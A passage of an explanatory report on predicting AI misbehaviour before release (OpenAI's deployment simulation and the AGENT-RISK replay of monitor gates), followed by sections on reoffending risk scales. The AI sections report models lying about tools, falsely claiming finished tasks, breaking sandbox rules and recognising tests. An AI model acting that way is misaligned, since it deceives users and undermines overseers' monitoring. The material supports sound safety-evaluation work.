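2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
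4. **Estimate.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

Users never see the new replies, so the simulation can't show how they would have reacted. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

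The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all using the versions that reason before answering. The study included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT use and may not hold elsewhere.

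The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly ways of misleading the user, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

An AI grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. Suppose the true rate of some behaviour is 6 per 100,000 and the simulation produces 2, a threefold error. If the grader also flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 on each side, the measured rates become 16 and 12, which makes the forecast look much more accurate than it is. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

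### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the rate would go up or down.

| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
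| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The simulation did much better on the larger changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Across all 20 categories, it was right for 84% of the changes that were 1.5-fold or larger.

However, the 54% is partly due to prompts that were too easy. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change, which counted as an error. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 of 10 for replay and 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. The 13 large changes also come from only three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, the one release the researchers forecast without having seen the outcomes.

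### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and observed rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. Across these 60 pairs, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. The median error was 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because rates differ far more between categories than between successive models. A forecaster who knows only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, which reuses the rates of GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

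The main test used a stricter score. If a forecaster predicts a rate p and K of N replies misbehave, then

loss = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss is better, and a forecaster minimises the expected loss by predicting the true rate. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories, including the simulation's best and worst results.

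| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (no-change forecast) | Simulation of GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

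The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no reviewer could have predicted from the previous model's rate. But the loss formula gives more weight to common behaviours, so the simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled that gain.

The simulation helped more often when the rate changed more. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A no-change forecast is already close when the rate changes little, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

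The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, and all five forecasts were too low, which is a concern. The largest error was 21-fold, for using search as a calculator. The no-change forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two in seven categories, but never by much more than a factor of five.

### How far the forecast was made in advance

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison forecasts. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

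The table shows the p-value at each stage. This is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Version of the analysis | Against no-change forecast | Against challenging prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after release, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

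The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory. They were also forecasting their own company's models, using private conversations that outsiders can't examine. They published the unfavourable results with the favourable ones, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

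### Finding misbehaviour nobody expected

The audit step looks for behaviours that aren't on the list. Its one success was retrospective. GPT-5.1 had started using search as a calculator, and the audit later identified this behaviour in a simulated release of the model. Williams and colleagues know of no other new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit missed no known cases, but finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of its sensitivity.

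For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviour, a developer needs adversarial testing or the extrapolation methods described earlier.

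### Separating errors of setting from errors of traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the product, or because users' conversations have changed since the developer sampled them. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on both its own real conversations and the older ones from GPT-5.2.

Suppose the simulation gives 10 cases per 100,000 on the old conversations and 12 on the new ones, while the real product has 30. The forecast of 10 is too low by a factor of 3. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the unrealistic setting for a factor of 2.5. The two errors can also partly cancel if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

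In the real data, the setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic setting, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the published scores don't show whether they are.

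An error caused by the simulated setting would cancel if it affected the old and new models equally and the forecaster used only the ratio between them. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, almost no change. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, the ratio method is closer than the direct forecast in four, further away in three and about the same in two. It would still suit a two-stage forecast, because it multiplies a rate the operator has already measured by the simulated ratio.

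Misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week while one model is in use, so the age of the sample matters. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the researchers began measuring GPT-5.4 in use. They chose a long window to cover a wide range of conversations, but now think the most recent ones might have been better.

The measured outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover only two weeks, from 12 to 26 March. A forecast that was accurate for those two weeks could be substantially wrong by the end of a quarter.

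### Whether the model can tell a simulation from real use

Real conversations should give a model fewer signs that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real use, simulated use, and a set of conventional tests that included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

First, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. They classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, depending on the type of test. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they mistook for tests were largely schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities.

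Another monitor searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. A third measure counted any reasoning about how the model was being overseen. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

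These results largely remove one objection to the method, because a model can't deliberately behave better in a simulation that it can't tell from real use. But the comparison used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

Some of the remaining signs come from ordinary faults. One reply in an online discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues reports that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files seem to prompt remarks about testing in both real and simulated use. If so, a simulation with fewer such faults than the product would make the model seem slightly less suspicious of being tested than it is in real use.

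### Simulating tools

A chatbot's reply depends mainly on the conversation, but an agent's next step may depend on a file, website or server that has changed since the recording. The developer also can't let an untested model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm being forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the response to each tool call. This second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only connections to network services. They tested this method on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent.

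A separate model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's and the judge's prompts, so a stronger judge might still spot differences. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different route, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

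When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past work in this setting, it misbehaved about as often as it had the first time. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and this result was a forecast of how it would behave when used inside OpenAI. Neither publication compares the forecast with how GPT-5.5 actually behaved there.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In its GPT-5.5 safety report, OpenAI uses it to estimate disallowed content and warns that both the traffic and its internal processing drift over time. Its GPT-5.6 report has separate sections on forecasting misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT and in internal use.

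### A version that outsiders can run

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, modestly better than guessing.

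In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Their forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but seldom accurate enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

The errors were about 37 times as large for six categories linked to tool use, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the data contain little that resembles an agent's work.

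Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of deception. When the graders didn't have this reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor could therefore make a rough forecast for a chatbot, but should not use that forecast for an agent.

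### What an agent's log can settle

Deployment simulation estimates the effect of a new model. Operators also change the rules around an agent while keeping the same model. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much can be learned about such a change from existing logs.

In the main example, an agent works by issuing commands. A monitor, a second model, scores the risk of each command from 0 to 1, and a gate acts on the score. The current gate lets every command run. A stopping gate would end the episode (one recorded run of the agent) at the first command that scores above a threshold. A retry gate would refuse that command and let the agent try something else.

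Their toy episode has four steps, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The operator is considering a threshold of 0.94. Nothing changes in the first two steps, so the log shows exactly what would have happened. At the third step the new gate would act, and the answer depends on what the operator wants to know:

- **What does stopping cost?** The log contains no stopped episode. The operator has to declare a value, for example that a stopped task counts as failed and causes no further harm.
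- **Would stopping have prevented the harm?** If the log records that harm happened at the second step, the gate would have come too late. If it happened at the fourth, the gate would have prevented it. If the log records only that the episode was harmful, the operator can't tell, and collecting more episodes in the same format won't help.
- **What would the agent do after a refusal?** Nothing in the log answers this. The operator can only say that the rest of the episode might be harmless or harmful, unless someone restores the agent's computer to its state just before the third step, refuses the command and lets the agent continue.

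Over many episodes, the estimate adds up three parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, gate never acts) + P(harm, gate stops the episode) + P(harm, agent continues after a refusal)

The log supplies the first part, and also the second if it records when harm occurred and the operator has stated the value of a stop. The third requires similar cases in the log, reruns from saved states, or upper and lower bounds.

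Recording when harm occurred allowed a much tighter guarantee. With 300 logged episodes, Zhao and colleagues could be 95% confident that a stopping gate would keep harm below 6.4% of episodes if the log recorded harm at each step. Without that field, the lowest limit they could guarantee was 15.9%.

### The assumptions behind a replay

Replaying a log assumes that, apart from the planned change, the model, tools, users and server settings stay as they were when the operator recorded the log. A silent update by the model's provider would break this assumption, and the operator could not detect it from the old log.

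Replay also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the change. An agent that knows about a gate may behave differently before the gate acts. Zhao and colleagues tested this by describing the stopping gate in the agent's instructions. The gate ended 181 of 400 episodes (45%), about 7 percentage points more than when the agent knew nothing about it (95% interval: 2 to 12 points). A company that tells its agent about new safety rules therefore can't rely on logs from before it did so.

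The forecast also depends on the value assumed for a stopped episode. In a replay of 1,000 episodes, a stopping gate reduced harm to 3.9% of episodes, and 372 episodes stopped before any harm occurred. If an employee then finished the task by hand and caused harm in one in ten of those 372 cases, the total would be 7.6%. Zhao and colleagues did not test how often harm follows a stop.

### The sandbox study

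For their largest experiment, Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 episodes in which an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, carried out tasks by running commands on an isolated computer. An episode counted as harmful if the agent broke any of four rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside two permitted folders. The researchers saved the computer's state before every command that the monitor scored above about 0.9. Their choice of which states to save did not depend on any particular gate.

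They then assessed two retry gates. An operator would approve a gate only if harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, each with 95% confidence. To check these assessments, they also ran both gates live on the same tasks.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes in which the gate acts | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
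| Harm, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | None possible | None possible |
| Decision from reruns, and from live runs | Reject | Approve |

The strict gate shows how the reruns fill the gap. It never acted in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92 it acted at the last step, when the agent could do nothing more, and 23 of those were already harmful. That left 2,837 episodes in which the agent could continue. From the log alone, the agents might have done no further harm after a refusal (10.0% in total) or might all have broken a rule (45.1%). When Zhao and colleagues ran these episodes on from the saved states, 730 ended up harmful, which gives

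(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8%

Simpler methods would have misled the operator. Treating each refusal as a stop gives a harm forecast of 24.4% for the lenient gate, which looks acceptable, but live harm was 28.8%. Ignoring the gate gives a forecast of 34.4% for both gates, more than double the live figure for the strict one.

The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent. Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards that a live test would have needed about twice as many to reach both correct decisions nine times out of ten. Rerunning takes fewer calls only if the log already exists, because producing it took another 102,779. An operator without a log would have done better to test the gates live, provided that was safe.

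In all four experiments that used reruns, live harm was higher than estimated, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. For both gates in the table, the gap is probably not due to chance alone. The restored computers may have differed from the originals in ways the researchers could not detect, because their checks compared only files.

More reruns do not fix this kind of error. Suppose 40% of episodes need reruns and the restored runs could misstate the risk by up to 5 percentage points. The overall estimate could then be off by up to 2 points. If the estimate is only 1 point below the operator's limit, no number of reruns can show that the change is safe.

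Harm in this sandbox was also very common. At the rates seen in ChatGPT, such as 35 per 100,000, a log of 7,200 episodes would contain two or three cases, and the bounds from unsettled episodes would be far wider than that count. AGENT-RISK has so far worked for frequent violations by small open models that weren't trying to evade the monitor.

### New models, rules, tools and users

The two methods suit different changes.

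| Planned change | Deployment simulation | AGENT-RISK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Gives a forecast of each rate, usually within a factor of two | Needs new runs from the start |
| New rule or filter | Possible in principle, but untested | Exact for stopping rules under its assumptions; needs reruns for retry rules |
| New tool | Covers only requests that people already make | Needs new runs wherever the agent learns of the tool |
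| New users | Works only if similar users are in the sample | Assumes that users stay the same |

The limits of a log are clearest when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues replaced a 14-billion-parameter agent with the 27-billion-parameter one and gave it the inputs from 99 logged episodes. The new model reproduced none of them from beginning to end, while the original reproduced all 99. Even changing the original model's numerical precision reduced the matches to one. A log of exact actions is therefore useless for a new model unless someone runs the model again. Deployment simulation avoids this problem because it generates only the next reply, which doesn't have to match the old one.

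For a new rule, AGENT-RISK is the more precise tool because it separates the episodes the rule would change from those it would not. An operator could also adapt deployment simulation by keeping the same model and regenerating replies under a revised system prompt. This would suit instructions that affect every reply, but Williams and colleagues did not report testing it.

Replays can also misestimate risk when agents share files or memory. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over a task from a first. The second agent caused harm in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean start, but in only 11.5% of runs in the real relay. When it started from the first agent's saved workspace, the rate was about 11.8%. An operator planning to connect two agents should therefore test the second on work left by the first.

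The effects of new tools and new users are harder to forecast by replay, because the records come from people who had different options or different needs. The shop in the earlier example could replay old refund disputes through its assistant with a dummy payment system and count how often the assistant would have paid out wrongly. That would give a useful starting estimate for the refund tool. But once customers learn that the assistant can send them money, some will argue longer or invent complaints, and the old conversations won't contain those attempts. The shop could first limit the tool to a small share of customers, then compare their refund disputes with the replay before giving the tool to everyone.

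## How well static and dynamic factors together predict human reoffending

Researchers have used reoffending to test whether forecasters become more accurate when they keep revising an estimate. A replay can estimate the effect of one planned change but can't test this. Probation and parole officers start with a score based on a person's history and rate changeable factors at intervals, and official records later show who reoffended. Much of the evidence concerns men convicted of sexual offences, for whom Canadian researchers developed a matching set of scales.

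### The scales and how assessors combine them

Static-99R scores facts that supervision can't change, such as criminal history and age at release. STABLE-2007 covers 13 factors that usually change over months or years, including impulsiveness and cooperation with supervision. ACUTE-2007 covers seven that can change within days, such as substance abuse and access to potential victims.

The two dynamic scales take very different amounts of time to score. Lee, Babchishin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time* that STABLE-2007 usually takes a 90- to 120-minute interview and a file review. Its developers recommend repeating it every six to twelve months. ACUTE-2007 adds five to ten minutes to a routine meeting, so officers can score it each time.

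*Forensic Application of Static and Dynamic Risk Factors* (Abbott, 2021) gives the rules for combining Static-99R and STABLE-2007 into five priority categories.

| Static-99R score | STABLE-2007 low (0–3) | STABLE-2007 moderate (4–11) | STABLE-2007 high (12 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or less | Low | Low | Moderate-low |
| 2 or 3 | Low | Moderate-low | Moderate-high |
| 4 or 5 | Moderate-low | Moderate-high | High |
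| 6 or more | High | High | Very high |

A man who scores 4 on Static-99R can be rated anywhere from moderate-low to high risk, depending on his current dynamic factors. If he scores 6, he stays in the top two categories even if his dynamic factors are favorable. The scales' workbook gives a five-year reoffending rate for each category. The original project report, *Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2007), also gives rules for adding the acute factors and estimates of relative risk over the next 45 days.

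The HCR-20, a guide to assessing the risk of violence, uses structured professional judgement instead of a lookup table. Its third version has 20 items, of which ten cover the person's history, five cover current clinical concerns and five cover managing future risk. The assessor marks each item as absent, possibly or partly present, or present, and then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high.

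Several of the best studies of reassessment use another scale, the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR). It has six slow-changing items, seven acute ones and six protective ones, such as supportive relationships.

Most of these studies measure discrimination with the C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for time. It is the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher score reoffends first. Researchers in this field treat 0.56 as a small effect, 0.64 as moderate and 0.71 as large.

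### What changeable factors add to a static baseline

Adding dynamic (changeable) factors to static ones improves predictions. Brankley, Babchishin and Hanson (2021) combined 21 studies of 6,955 people and found that Static-99R and STABLE-2007 together predicted reoffending better than Static-99R alone. Van den Berg and colleagues (2018) combined 13 samples, totalling 3,747 people, that used several dynamic scales. After they allowed for static scores, dynamic scores had a hazard ratio of 1.09 for reoffending (95% interval 1.06 to 1.12).

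A hazard ratio compares the rates at which people with different scores reoffend. Abbott describes the effect as small. However, if the ratio is for a one-point difference on a scale, as it usually is in such analyses, a man who scores ten points higher than another man with the same static score would reoffend at about 2.4 times that man's rate.

Static factors are still the stronger predictors in some settings. *But does it actually work* summarizes a study by Helmus and colleagues of 4,433 men in British Columbia, in which Static-99R was more accurate than the dynamic scale, although each improved prediction when added to the other. Adding changeable factors to the model of violence in psychiatric hospitals mentioned at the start raised its AUC by only 0.02.

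The gain looks much larger in Lloyd, Stone and Coulter's *Enhancing Criminogenic Needs Assessment with Regular Reassessments of Acute Dynamic Risk* (2024). Twenty-seven US federal probation officers in Oklahoma completed 2,024 roughly monthly DRAOR assessments of 244 high-risk people. Criminal history alone gave a C-index of 0.59 for any failure on supervision, and adding the latest acute score raised it to 0.77.

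Much of that gain may come from how the study counted failures. Of the 126 failures, 79 were revocations, in which a court ends someone's supervision because they broke its conditions. An officer who rates a person's drug use as a problem may also report it to the court, so the rating and the outcome can reflect the same opinion. For the 47 new crimes, the gain was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.70. For violent crimes, the increase was from 0.55 to 0.67, but there were only 21 of them. The study also included only high-risk people, whose criminal histories were similar, so criminal history looks like a weaker predictor than it would in a mixed group.

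How much changeable factors improve prediction can also depend on the outcome being predicted. Penney, Ulrich and Maheandiran (2023), in *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking*, scored the records of 86 psychiatric patients with a history of stalking. Updated scores on the HCR-20's changeable items helped predict further stalking, but the historical items were the main predictors of other violence. The study was small, and the psychiatrist who coded the later assessments knew what each patient had done in earlier periods.

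### Whether predictions go out of date

If a rating goes out of date, it should predict the next month better than the next six months. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 795 men whose cases were used in developing the two dynamic scales, and on 4,221 men under ordinary supervision in British Columbia. They counted only reoffending within a set time after the last assessment, and varied that time from 30 to 180 days.

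Accuracy generally fell as the time window grew. In British Columbia, the C-index of ACUTE-2007 for any reoffending was 0.708 at 30 days and 0.680 at 180 days. The C-index of STABLE-2007 fell from 0.746 to 0.696 for any reoffending and from 0.793 to 0.697 for sexual reoffending.

These figures probably exaggerate the decay. The C-index for sexual reoffending of the men's first STABLE-2007 scores, which nobody had updated, fell by almost the same amount, from 0.787 in the 30-day analysis to 0.686 in the 180-day one. Some of this drop could be because the first score was also the latest for men with only one assessment. But men who reoffend within a month of an assessment may also be easier to identify, whatever the age of the score. The 30-day figure is based on only 24 reoffences, and Lee and colleagues caution that standard tests can't directly compare C-indices from different time windows.

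It is also unclear which scale goes out of date faster. Public Safety Canada's *Research Summary* of the study concludes that ACUTE-2007 does, as its design suggests. But in British Columbia, the C-index for sexual reoffending fell more for STABLE-2007 (about 0.10) than for ACUTE-2007 (about 0.04). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern was not entirely consistent.

No score expired completely. First assessments still predicted reoffending in every analysis, so old evidence was worth keeping even when newer evidence was better.

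### Whether reassessment helps

A cleaner test compares how well first and updated scores predict reoffending for the same people over the same period. The table shows the C-index in British Columbia for reoffending within 180 days of the last assessment.

| Scale and outcome | First score only | Updated every 180 days | Updated at every assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACUTE-2007, sexual | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.671 |
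| ACUTE-2007, violent | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.666 |
| ACUTE-2007, any | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| STABLE-2007, sexual | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| STABLE-2007, violent | 0.647 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
| STABLE-2007, any | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.696 |

Updating ACUTE-2007 scores at every assessment, about every 40 days on average, raised the C-index by 0.03 to 0.045. Updating them only every 180 days barely raised it for violent and general reoffending. Updating STABLE-2007 scores raised it by at most 0.015. These gains are small but probably real, because the fully updated scores also fit the data better on a separate measure in all six comparisons. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating ACUTE-2007 at least every 30 days and STABLE-2007 every six months.

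*Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), a larger study from New Zealand, used 68,667 DRAOR assessments of 3,421 people, about 20 each. Updated scores predicted reoffending better than first scores. The latest score also predicted better than an average of recent ones, which suggests that the ratings tracked real changes in people. If people had stayed the same and only the ratings had fluctuated, averaging would have reduced the noise and improved prediction.

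Howard and Dixon (2013) reached a similar conclusion about the OASys Violence Predictor (OVP), which prison and probation services in England and Wales use. Lee and colleagues list their study among those in which reassessment improved prediction.

They also list an exception, *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?* (Viljoen et al., 2017), in which research assistants rated 156 young people on probation every three months for a year. The assistants completed 624 assessments using two established tools for adolescents. Over a two-year follow-up, later ratings predicted reoffending no better than the first ones, even though the assistants had come to know the young people better. Accuracy did not decline with time either.

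The two results conflict less than they appear to. A gain of 0.03, like the one for ACUTE-2007, would be hard to detect in 156 people. Even if half of them reoffended, the 95% margin around a single AUC near 0.68 would be about ±0.08. The New Zealand officers also reassessed people far more often and tried to predict imminent reoffending, while the youth study followed people for two years. A rating of someone's mood or housing this week may predict reoffending well over the next week but poorly over the next year. The youth researchers advise checking whether young people on ordinary probation change much in such short periods, and whether the tools would detect those changes.

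The favourable studies also warrant some caution, because people who helped develop the scales worked on them. Hanson co-wrote STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, and Lloyd co-wrote the DRAOR's 2017 scoring manual.

### Whether change predicts anything beyond the latest score

Two men might both score 6 on an acute scale today, though one scored 2 last month and the other scored 6. Reassessment is useful if today's scores predict reoffending better than last month's. That would not show whether the man whose score rose is riskier than the man whose score stayed the same.

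Researchers can easily confuse these claims. If a model already contains the first score, adding the change since then is the same as adding the latest score:

a · first + b · (latest − first) = (a − b) · first + b · latest

A finding that change predicts reoffending "beyond the baseline" therefore shows only that the latest score does. To show that change itself matters, researchers have to find that adding it improves a model that already contains the latest score.

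In the Oklahoma study, change since the first assessment did not measurably improve prediction once the latest score was known. When Lloyd, Stone and Coulter put both acute scores in one model, each point on the latest score multiplied the rate of failure by about 1.35, while each point on the first score multiplied it by 1.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

In *Do Some Dynamic Risk Factors Signal Imminent Recidivism?*, however, Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek (2023) studied high-risk men on parole in New Zealand and found that short-term change in acute scores predicted imminent reoffending, even after they allowed for the latest acute score. Large variation in acute scores was also a warning sign, but large variation in slow-changing scores was not. A man whose acute score has just risen from 2 to 6 may therefore be a greater concern than one whose score has stayed at 6, at least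 for the next few weeks.

In *Risk State and Purportedly Dynamic Risk Factors*, Blanchard (2021) studied offenders and psychiatric patients whom assessors rated about once a month, up to six times, using two structured guides, the HCR-20 and the START. Many current ratings predicted violence after Blanchard adjusted for first ratings and for the HCR-20's historical scale, but very few items predicted it when change scores were used instead.

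One likely reason is measurement error. Most ratings stayed the same from one month to the next, and changes too large to be error were rare. A change score contains the errors of two ratings. Suppose each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point and people's true changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the observed changes is then 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25, and only 11% of it comes from true change. A change score used alone also leaves out the starting point, so a fall from 12 to 10 looks better than a steady 2.

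### The objection that static and dynamic factors measure the same thing

Ward and Beech (2015), as summarised by Abbott, suggest that static and dynamic factors measure the same tendencies that lead to reoffending, but in different ways. For example, an impulsive man's long list of convictions counts as a static factor, while an assessor's rating of how impulsive he is today counts as a dynamic one. This would explain why dynamic scores add so little to predictions based on static scores.

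The overlap is also a reason to avoid long lists of factors. Abbott describes a study by Mokros and colleagues that tested 255 combinations of risk factors for violence. The most accurate combination used only two factors, age and one part of a psychopathy checklist.

Even if the static and dynamic scales share a cause, the dynamic scale contains newer information about it. A man's past convictions don't go away when he stops drinking, but his acute score can fall. In the reassessment studies, updated acute scores predict reoffending better than old ones.

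But even if a dynamic factor improves prediction, that doesn't show that changing it would change the risk. Losing a job may lead to reoffending, or the same troubles may cause both. Officers also respond to high scores, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If closer supervision prevents a crime, the high score that prompted it looks like a false alarm. Lloyd, Stone and Coulter had no information about how officers intervened, and recommend that future studies examine this.

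### The objection that better ranking doesn't give a probability

Laws in 21 US states and a federal law allow a court to confine someone indefinitely after he has served a sentence for a sexual crime if a mental disorder makes him "likely" to commit another. Evaluators often testify that dynamic factors make a man more likely to reoffend than his Static-99R score implies, without saying by how much. Abbott, a psychologist in independent practice, argues that nobody has shown that dynamic factors do this.

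His central point is that the research shows dynamic factors help to rank people by risk, but a court needs a calibrated probability to judge whether one man's risk crosses a threshold. Some shortcuts for converting correlations into probabilities give impossible results. If 10% of a group reoffend and a factor has a correlation of 0.30 with reoffending, one common rule of thumb gives a reoffending rate of 25% for men with the factor and −5% for men without it.

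Abbott's example shows how little a high dynamic score may change the estimate. A man who scores 7 on Static-99R and 12 on STABLE-2007 falls in a combined category with a five-year reoffending rate of 26.8% (95% interval: 17.4% to 36.3%). Static-99R alone gives 27.2% or 30.7%, depending on which group the evaluator compares him with.

Abbott also looked at observed five-year reoffending in two Canadian datasets, of 513 and 350 men. Within each band of Static-99R scores, he compared the men in each combined category with the whole band and found no significant difference. This test is weak, as he partly acknowledges, because the groups were small. Each group was also compared with a band that included it, which makes any difference look smaller.

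In the second dataset, 7 of the 60 men with Static-99R scores of 6 or more reoffended, all of them among the 34 with high STABLE-2007 scores. Comparing those 34 with the other 26 gives a p-value of about 0.02. This comparison was picked from several, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives little support to the view that STABLE-2007 makes no difference to the reoffending rate.

Looman, Goldstein and colleagues, including Abbott, conclude in *Predictive Validity of Stable-2007 in Incarcerated Samples* that STABLE-2007 adds to the predictions of Static-99R for men assessed in custody. In his own review of such men, Abbott counts five studies out of seven in which the total STABLE-2007 score added nothing significant. But all the coefficients he reports are positive, and one of the five is a sample of 442 men for which he reports a significant gain in the text (p = 0.009). Brankley and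 colleagues pooled these and other studies and found no more variation between them than chance would produce.

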